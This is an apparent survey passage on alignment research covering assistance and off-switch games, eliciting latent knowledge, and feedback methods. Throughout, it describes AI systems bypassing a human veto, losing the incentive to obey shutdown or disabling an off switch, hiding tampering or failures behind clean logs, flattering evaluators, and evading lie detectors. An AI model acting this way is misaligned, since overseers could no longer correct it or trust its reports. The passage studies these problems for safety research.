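Researchers have begun to solve larger assistance games, mostly by letting at least one player see the whole state. Laidlaw and colleagues did so in 2025 for a game based on Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) prove guarantees for simpler games. Tong's game has private information on both sides, but no physical state that carries over between rounds.

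| Work | Only the human sees | Only the AI sees | Both see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The house she wants | Nothing | The blocks and both players' positions |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | What she wants in each round | Nothing | Her action and the reward |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | The structure she wants | Nothing | The blocks |
| Tong | How she values outcomes | Whether the proposed action is safe | The proposal and any outcome |

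In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to search through possible future moves.

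With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real people also needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When a person broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the other excess blocks. But since both players see all the blocks, the assistant can't hide a mistake, so these results don't test whether such training prevents deception.

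Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which what the human wants can change each round. The AI sees only the human's action before it responds, and then sees the reward. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between the players' total reward and a set fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. Their algorithms guarantee the players at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's reward in the long run. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

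Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% target grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of the human's actions to policies for the AI, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

To achieve this, the human has to run a planning algorithm for both players and follow her half of the plan, changing it only rarely so that the AI can learn how to respond. Real users won't do this. The AI also has to see the true reward after every round. If it saw her ratings instead, and she could see only part of each outcome, it would learn to produce what looks good to her, as in RLHF.

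Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider games in which a single action by the human can fully reveal her goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that she wants both at the side.

She places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first design would always do this, while someone who wanted the second would do it half the time, since either order works. By Bayes' rule, the robot raises the probability of the first design from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it places its block on top. If she had started on top, it would have been sure that she wanted the second design. She therefore can't get the first design with either move. Assuming that she chooses more rationally wouldn't change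 the robot's conclusion.

Their algorithm has the robot assume that she chooses her action to inform it. Someone who wanted a block on top would put it there herself to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants both there. After one move, the robot gets either design right. This works whenever the human can signal each goal with a different action at no loss to herself, and the computation is no harder than planning with a known goal.

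The method relies on her knowing how the robot will interpret her. If she does, they always build the right structure. If she builds without thinking about what the robot will infer from her moves, it misreads her whenever she wants the second design and happens to start at the side. Because of these misreadings, they build the right structure 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary robot.

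## When an informed AI should defer to a less informed human

A person can reveal her preferences by placing a block or choosing a route. She can also reveal them by approving or stopping an AI's proposal, but only to the extent that she understands what she is judging. For example, an operator who lets a robot go ahead may want the likely result, or may not know that a shelf is about to collapse.

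### Why uncertainty gives an AI a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot considering a single action. The robot can act immediately, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has the same objective as the human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

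*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

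Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, he is 90% sure that she wants it, and asking her is worth 40.5, against 40 for booking outright.

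An advantage that small disappears if Alice makes even a few mistakes. Asking is better with the first range unless she answers wrongly more than about 31% of the time, but with the second, booking without asking is better once her error rate exceeds 1.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers can't solve this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful.

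The theorem also assumes that the robot values information. Neth points out that an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might refuse free information because it could be misleading.

In all these cases, Alice knows what the hotel is worth to her, even if she sometimes gives the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a human has reason to keep an off switch even if the robot knows her preferences, because she might know a fact that the robot doesn't. They don't analyse the reverse case, in which the robot knows a fact that she doesn't.

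### When her veto gets the answer backwards

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's three choices but lets each player see only part of the state, which includes the human's preferences. The players still share one payoff, the human is rational, and asking does not itself reduce the payoff.

In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

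| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human can't infer from its request which code it has. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The pair earns 1 on average.

She refuses legacy code on the system where it works and approves it on the system where it fails, so asking her about it is worth −0.5 on average. Running it without asking is worth 1. The pair does best when the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for her answer only when it has modern code, which raises the overall average to 1.75.

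So an assistant that shares the user's goals has a reason to bypass her veto, even though she is rational. It would lose that reason if it could tell her which code it had. She would then approve only compatible code, and the pair would earn 2 on average if the assistant always waited for her decision.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows about the state, the AI can always wait and still play optimally. This result covers the original off-switch game and holds even if the human doesn't know everything. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to wait. If one player can send a message that conveys everything it has seen, the other can make the decision.

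### More information, fewer requests

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, contrary to what these results might suggest. A variant of the file example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Running code A | Running code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
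| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves code on 2.0 and refuses it otherwise. The assistant always waits for her decision, and the pair earns 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, she can refuse code B on 1.0 and approve it on 1.1. But those answers are wrong for code A on both versions, so the assistant runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, which raises the average to 1.33.

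Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Novices always benefit, but experts benefit only if there are many bugs. The programmer knows her own skill but not the number of bugs. An assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" asks her unless there are many. One that can't tell "some" from "many" fixes the bugs without asking in either case, because an expert, if asked, would refuse the useful fixes along with the harmful ones.

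Giving the AI more messages to choose from has similarly uneven effects on how often it waits. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the AI always waits if it can send no messages, rarely waits if it can choose between two, and always waits if it can choose among three. With the payoffs they give, always waiting is tied for best in the two-message case, because the AI can use one message for two different observations. Their result holds if one payoff is raised by half, which breaks the tie.

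Extra information or messages never reduce the pair's reward in optimal play, so how often an AI asks the human is a poor measure of how well the two share what they know. Garber and colleagues constructed these games to prove that such effects are possible, and they do not establish how often the effects occur in practice.

### A warning that sounds like a routine request

Tong's example of a warehouse robot shows what happens when a request doesn't change the human's mind. The robot can detect a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Tong builds on the interface in Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), where the AI chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to trust it or step in. The values of the grab come from this table.

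| Outcome of the grab | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if a bracket is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

Averaging gives the earlier values of +430 for a sound shelf and −840 for a broken bracket. The robot knows which column of chances applies, and the operator knows the column of values.

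As before, she thinks there is a 30% chance of a broken bracket and expects the grab to be worth 49. Under the rule Tong calls *myopic*, she judges a request by what she believed before it arrived, so the robot has no reason to ask and lose 100 by doing so.

Like the driver who ignores a display with nothing useful on it, they are in a trap that neither can escape by changing alone.

They can escape it if both treat a request as a warning and she responds by stopping the grab. The robot assigns a 50% probability to her having the values in the table. Otherwise, she would want the grab to go ahead even with a broken bracket. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and loses 100. Since hazards occur 30% of the time, the average gain over never asking is 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96.

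If the robot and the human have agreed on what asking means, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would stop the grab exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The frequency of broken brackets affects the total gain but not this threshold, because the robot asks only when it knows a bracket is broken. Under the myopic rule, her prior probability of a hazard must also exceed 430/1,270, or about 34%. Tong's gap between the myopic rule and the team optimum comes from cases that meet the first condition but not the second.

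This makes the myopic operator better off in a slightly more dangerous warehouse. If 35% of brackets were broken and she knew it, she would stop the grab whenever the robot asked. The robot would then ask about every hazard, and she would get about 245 on average (0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100), compared with 49 when 30% are broken.

The warning can help without being perfectly reliable. Suppose the robot asks about every hazard but also about some safe grabs, and an operator with the values in the table stops every grab it asks about. Each false alarm loses 100 and, half the time, also loses the 430 from a good grab. Asking is still better than staying silent as long as the robot gives false alarms on fewer than about 44% of safe grabs.

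Garber and colleagues study a similar human, who ignores what the AI's decision to wait implies. Giving her more information can lower the pair's average reward. Suppose an action is worth 1 in one situation, −4 in a second, and either 2 or −3 in a third, depending on a sign only the AI sees. If she can tell all three apart, she approves the action only in the first, and the average reward is 0.33. If she can recognise only the second, she approves the action in the other two. The AI can then switch itself off when it sees the bad sign, which raises the average to 0.5.

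*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes ranking deference above every other goal, so the AI waits for the human regardless of what each of them knows. This alone would not help the warehouse operator. If the robot always asked, its asking would give her no information, and she would approve every grab because its expected value is 49. But Nayebi's AI can also send messages, which must be true. Being useful is still one of its goals, though the lowest-ranked, so it has a reason to tell her about the bracket.

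Nayebi also proves that an AI can be either obedient or beneficial without being both. His guarantee that the result is not harmful on average holds only if the human stops the AI whenever she has reason to expect that stopping is better. The warehouse operator meets this condition even when she lets the shelf collapse, because the grab is worth 49 given what she knows.

### Learning from accidents and from requests

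In Tong's repeated version, the hazard persists from round to round and the operator sees the result of each grab. A toppled stack or dropped item proves that the bracket is broken. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a broken bracket, so it raises her probability that the bracket is broken from 30% to about 46%. When the bracket is broken, any result of a single grab therefore raises her probability above 34%, so from the second round on, the robot asks and she stops it.

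She learns much more slowly if the results are less revealing. Tong bounds the average number of grabs needed to take her past the threshold:

L / η ≤ average number of grabs ≤ (L + M) / η

L is the distance in log-odds from her initial belief to the threshold, η is the average evidence from one grab, and M is the most evidence one grab can give. Suppose a broken bracket causes a visible accident 10% of the time and a sound shelf does so 5% of the time, with the threshold still at 34%. Then L is 0.18, η is 0.021 and M is 0.69, so she needs between 9 and 42 grabs on average.

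The robot can speed this up by asking even though she will approve the first time. Tong assumes that she decides how to respond before she sees the request but takes it into account in the next round. If she knows that the robot asks only about hazards, one request makes her certain, and she stops every later grab the robot asks about. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, asking only about hazards beats never asking if the chance that she has the values in the table is above about 13%, compared with a threshold of 12% for a single round.

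Never asking is a weak alternative, though, because it leaves out what she learns from accidents. In the warehouse, she learns enough from one grab, so asking in the first round wastes 100. Asking early is more useful when she would otherwise need dozens of harmful grabs to notice the problem. Tong does not work out which approach is better in general.

The signalling result also assumes that the operator already knows what a request means and is only slow to act on it. It doesn't explain how an operator who has seen hundreds of routine requests would come to treat the next one as a warning.

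### Lasting damage and different goals

The largest omission in Tong's model is that nothing in the physical world carries over between rounds. A toppled stack doesn't block the aisle for the next grab, so the operator can learn from an accident and carry on. If the first accident injured someone, the operator would learn too late to prevent the injury. The model also leaves out repairs, so the robot incurs a penalty every round for reporting the same bracket, whereas a real operator could have it fixed after the first warning. Tong identifies lasting changes to the world as an open problem.

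In this model, stopping the robot also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show why a permanent shutdown is harder to accept. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds, and the human tells it to switch off after its first proposal. It learns that she dislikes that proposal, but another action might still be worth something to her, so it has a reason to stay on and propose that action. They remove this reason by letting her say "wait" to reject a proposal without ending the game. If she switches the robot off instead, it can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

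All these games also assume that the AI shares the human's goals. A robot that cared only about speed would have no reason to report a broken bracket, so its silence would not be evidence that the shelf was sound. In Tong's game, the operator can't stop a robot that doesn't ask, so she can use her veto only if the robot chooses to ask. A robot that wanted to avoid difficult grabs could also give an agreed warning when there was no hazard.

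An AI can lose its reason to defer even if its developer intended it to share the human's goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the AI's model of the reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. For example, if Rob's model wrongly ruled out that Alice dislikes the hotel, Rob would treat her refusal as a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI will regard an override as a loss if it treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI that is still uncertain what the human wants, but has another way to find out, might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

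## Ways to narrow the gap in what is seen

The warehouse operator would have stopped the grab if she had known about the broken bracket. Several proposals would give people such information before they judge, by questioning the AI, waiting for outcomes, or making a few thorough inspections. Another option is to leave what the evaluator sees unchanged and ask her what she believed.

### Asking the AI what happened

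Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building that guards a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. A model predicts what the camera would show under each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same. The robot hand in front of the camera posed the same problem, but here the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

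Adding cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They argue that the prediction model must represent the tampering somewhere, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. They would add a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter whose answers match the model's own representation of the world.

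The obvious method is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would get all of those scenes right:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond's location inside the model and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

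They disagree only about scenes that would fool a person, and the training data contains none.

This is another form of confusing beliefs with values. The AI in the backup example attributed a choice to the woman's values when it also depended on her beliefs. Here the labels depend on what the evaluator believed, but the training process treats them as records of what happened. In both cases, the data fit two explanations that make different predictions only when the person is wrong.

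Suppose the installer had a reporter, and the user asked it whether CUDA had failed to install. A direct translator would answer yes after a suppressed failure. The user would then value the run at −5, below the −4 of a visible failure, and her feedback would discourage suppression. A human simulator would repeat her own estimate from the log, a 20% chance of failure. She would still value the run at −0.2, and training would keep rewarding suppression.

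Mistakes in the labels make the human simulator more likely. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenes, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches 990.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case where it would produce a bad reporter. A counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually will.

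One idea is to have a person operate the building, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scenes herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. She exploits flaw 9, while the observers consider only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers gets her scenes wrong. But the idea can still fail if the reporter simulates a much more careful observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter matches every label but misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

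Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. But the dictionary may grow with the AI's model of the world, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough AI, the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

A more promising idea is to compare answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could spot it, the reporter is probably simulating a person. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts which checks people will run and gives answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive, because passing the checks might take more computation than answering honestly. The Alignment Research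 Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the basic difficulty as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective however circumstances change. If the evaluator's errors in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If she makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, even if an engineer labels every program in the training set correctly, the agent may learn to predict her labels, including the wrong ones she would give to code with well-hidden bugs.

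The second result is less pessimistic than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, and it applies to methods that don't favour any one agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, although the dictionary counterexample shows that simplicity might favour either reporter. The theorems also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem can arise even when the AI has no alien concepts. Such concepts would presumably make it harder.

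### Recent attempts to get honest answers

An AI that never sees the evaluator's labels can't copy the mistakes in them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training examples. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and adds or revises them one at a time. It searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, for example, would be a contradiction.

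Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. People are bad at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, and the method reached 80% accuracy on this task, against 60% for human annotators. But when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the model's labels were no better than chance, because it had no basis for inferring that rule.

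The method therefore finds a concept that comes easily to the model, which need not be the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one experiment, a model had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. They also tried training sets with almost no wrong examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method they tested worked reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. For ELK, the mention of a character's opinion is the most worrying difficulty, because any model trained on human writing will have a concept of what people believe.

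In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed feedback but told the model how flawed it was. The model checked a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s measured how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. Each training prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a case the model had not seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction.

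This is a modest step towards ELK. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and whenever it was below 1 the truthful answer earned more reward. So training included evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the model only had to generalise a little beyond them. For the diamond, it would have to generalise to facts that no evaluator in training could check.

Developers could also give evaluators a lie detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025) added one to the step where people or models label responses in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The model could learn to fool the detector, but their summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), reports that deception fell under three conditions: the detector caught most lies, training used existing responses instead of new ones from the model, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The last two give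 the model less chance to find lies that the detector misses.

It's hard to know how good such detectors are. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models built to test them could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, so a detector that found no lie may have been right. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The installer's clean log is an example, since every line in it is true. Greater ability also doesn't seem to make models more honest, since *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

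Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers feedback that depends only on behaviour, so it may not apply to methods that examine the model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a system to describe that activity in ordinary language. These descriptions also need checking, because a fluent explanation can come from information in the describing system instead of information in the model.

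### Rating the advice after seeing the result

A user who can't check an assistant's claims may find out later whether they were true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes when people give feedback. In its main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, but the customer can't. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. An optimistic lie earns a good rating because the customer expects a good television.

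*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) adds a step in which a language model simulates the outcome of the customer's decision about what to buy. The evaluator says which of two conversations was better only after this simulation. During training, a language model also played the customer and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise at the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

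They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and decided whether to buy. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
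| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they saw what they had bought. This is good evidence, from real people's decisions, that the timing of feedback matters. It is weaker evidence of how people would rate conversations in training, since none of the training feedback came from real people.

Hindsight also reveals overestimates much more readily than missed opportunities. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so those whom a chatbot wrongly talked out of a good television would have no reason to regret it. Likewise, a user whose assistant stops after installing the drivers may never find out that CUDA would have installed without trouble.

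Some outcomes arrive too late to use. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of the aftermath, the part she hasn't seen can change the comparison between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on each later step. If rewards differ by at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the limit falls below 1 after 21 steps. If γ is 0.99, it takes 458. The guarantee comes from counting late harms for less, so it offers little comfort to someone who cares about them. With γ at 0.9, a harm 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size.

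Simulating the outcome avoids waiting for it, but the simulator can be wrong. Liang and colleagues address this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input, so that nothing the chatbot writes can make the simulated outcome look better. They tested this approach by replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model.

| Training feedback | Customer's rating | True value |
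|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from the large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Using a poorer simulator reduced the benefit only slightly. But the task was easy to simulate, since whether a television has 8K resolution depends on a line in a table. Keeping the conversation out of the simulation doesn't stop the chatbot from exploiting errors that the simulator makes without it. Suppose the simulator predicts that one brand's televisions will last ten years, when most fail within two. The chatbot will still get better ratings by recommending that brand.

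A simulator also needs more information than the evaluator has. Given only the installer's log, it could not determine whether CUDA worked any better than the user can, but a program with access to the machine could run a test calculation. Predicting how people will act on advice is even harder. *HumanLM* (2026) reports that existing user simulators mostly imitate people's style and miss the beliefs behind their responses.

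### A few thorough inspections and many quick ones

A developer could also pay someone to examine the machine itself. Doing this for every run would be too expensive, so the developer would have to divide a budget between thorough judgments and cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on language tasks with two possible answers. They set a notional cost of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for an unreliable label from a small language model. They then trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and the expensive ones second.

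| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget was very small, the model learned more from many cheap labels than from a few expensive ones. When it was large, buying cheap labels was a waste. In between, the model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and training on the expensive ones then corrected that rough idea. In the best mixture, cheap labels took up about half of a $257 budget and about 4% of a $1,025 budget.

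Larger models needed fewer expensive labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a test of general knowledge after training on 10 examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted. This suggests that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to learn what it was being asked.

The small model that supplied the cheap labels saw the same questions as everyone else but was worse at answering them, so the experiment measures a gap in skill. People who see only part of what happened make a different kind of error, since they all go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem suggests that a capable model would learn such errors well, so the expensive labels would have more to correct.

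Mallen and Belrose also tried using the expensive labels on the examples the model was least certain about after the cheap stage, which raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%. But if every user has approved of logs that hide a failure, the model will be confident about those logs, and this method will skip them. Random inspection would find them, but slowly. If 2% of runs contain a hidden failure, 135 random inspections will find about three. Inspecting only the runs whose logs don't mention CUDA would find them much faster, but somebody has to suspect those logs first.

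The reward model needs the inspectors' findings as well as their verdicts. Suppose inspectors correctly value every suppressed failure at −5 and every early stop at 1, but the reward model still receives only the log. The two look the same there, so the model learns roughly their average. If a third of these runs are hidden failures, that average is −1. An open failure scores −4, so training would still favour suppressing the error despite the correct labels.

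### Asking people what they believed

The developer could find out what the user believed when she compared the logs, instead of showing her more. She prefers the driver-only log to the one with a CUDA error by 3.8, and says there is a 20% chance that the driver-only log hides a failure. That gives one equation with two unknowns, the value of an early stop and the value of a hidden failure.

A second belief provides the missing equation. Suppose the developer tells the user that another assistant hides failures more often, so that a driver-only log from it has a 60% chance of hiding one. Her preference for that log falls to 1.4. The chance of a hidden failure has risen by 40 percentage points and the log's value has fallen by 2.4, so a hidden failure must be worth 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 less than an early stop. An early stop is then worth 3.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 5 more than an open failure, and a hidden failure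 is worth 1 less than an open one. These are the true values, and her preferences reveal them even though she never sees a hidden failure.

As with the backups, she may not act on the belief she states. Suppose she says 20% and 60% but compares the logs as if the chances were 30% and 50%. Her preferences are then 3.2 and 2.0. The same calculation now makes a hidden failure worth 0.8 more than an open one, so the developer would train the assistant to hide failures after all.

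Payment based on accuracy can encourage people to report their beliefs carefully. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the square of its error. If the person comparing the logs reports a probability p of a hidden failure, her penalty is (1 − p)² if there was one and p² if there wasn't. If she believes the chance is 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, and 0.17 for reporting 10% or 30%. But scoring her requires knowing whether there was a hidden failure, so the developer still needs to inspect some runs. Even if she reports carefully, she may have used a different belief when she compared the logs.

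The AI can also ask questions, which helps most when the human knows something it doesn't. An AI that recommends route B to the driver every day gains her 5 over route A when the bridge is open and loses her 5 when it is closed, for an average gain of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. If it first asks her each morning whether the bridge is open, her average gain is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Asking is worthwhile as long as having to answer reduces that gain by less than 1.5. An AI that doesn't know the bridge can close couldn't ask this, but it could ask why she took route A today.

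Asking people questions can still fail to reveal what they want, as it often did in the product-ranking experiment. Training on immediate ratings may also discourage an AI from asking, because a question delays the answer, while a confident guess looks complete. Ratings given after the outcome would reflect any improvement that came from asking.

### What each remedy requires people to trust

| Remedy | Gap it closes | What has to be trustworthy |
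|---|---|---|
| Questioning the AI | The AI knows something that the evaluator can't see | The AI's answers, in exactly the cases where nobody can check them |
| Feedback after real outcomes | The evaluator has to guess at consequences | Very little about the AI, if the consequences are visible and arrive in time |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | The same | The simulator, which may be the same AI |
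| Mixing thorough and quick judgments | Evidence exists but is expensive to examine | The inspection, which the AI must be unable to influence |
| Asking people what they believed | The learner doesn't know how the evaluator interpreted what she saw | People's reports of their own beliefs |
| Clarifying questions from the AI | The AI doesn't know what the human sees or wants | The AI's choice of questions, which could lead her towards an answer |

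Thorough inspection requires the least trust in the AI, and it can test the other remedies. An inspector who opens the vault can check the reporter's answer about the diamond, and one who examines the machine can check a simulated outcome or score a stated belief. But passing every possible inspection doesn't prove that a model reports what it knows, because a human simulator that has learned to predict the inspectors would also pass. If no inspector could recognise the tampering, only the AI's own knowledge would reveal it, and no known training method is certain to elicit that knowledge.
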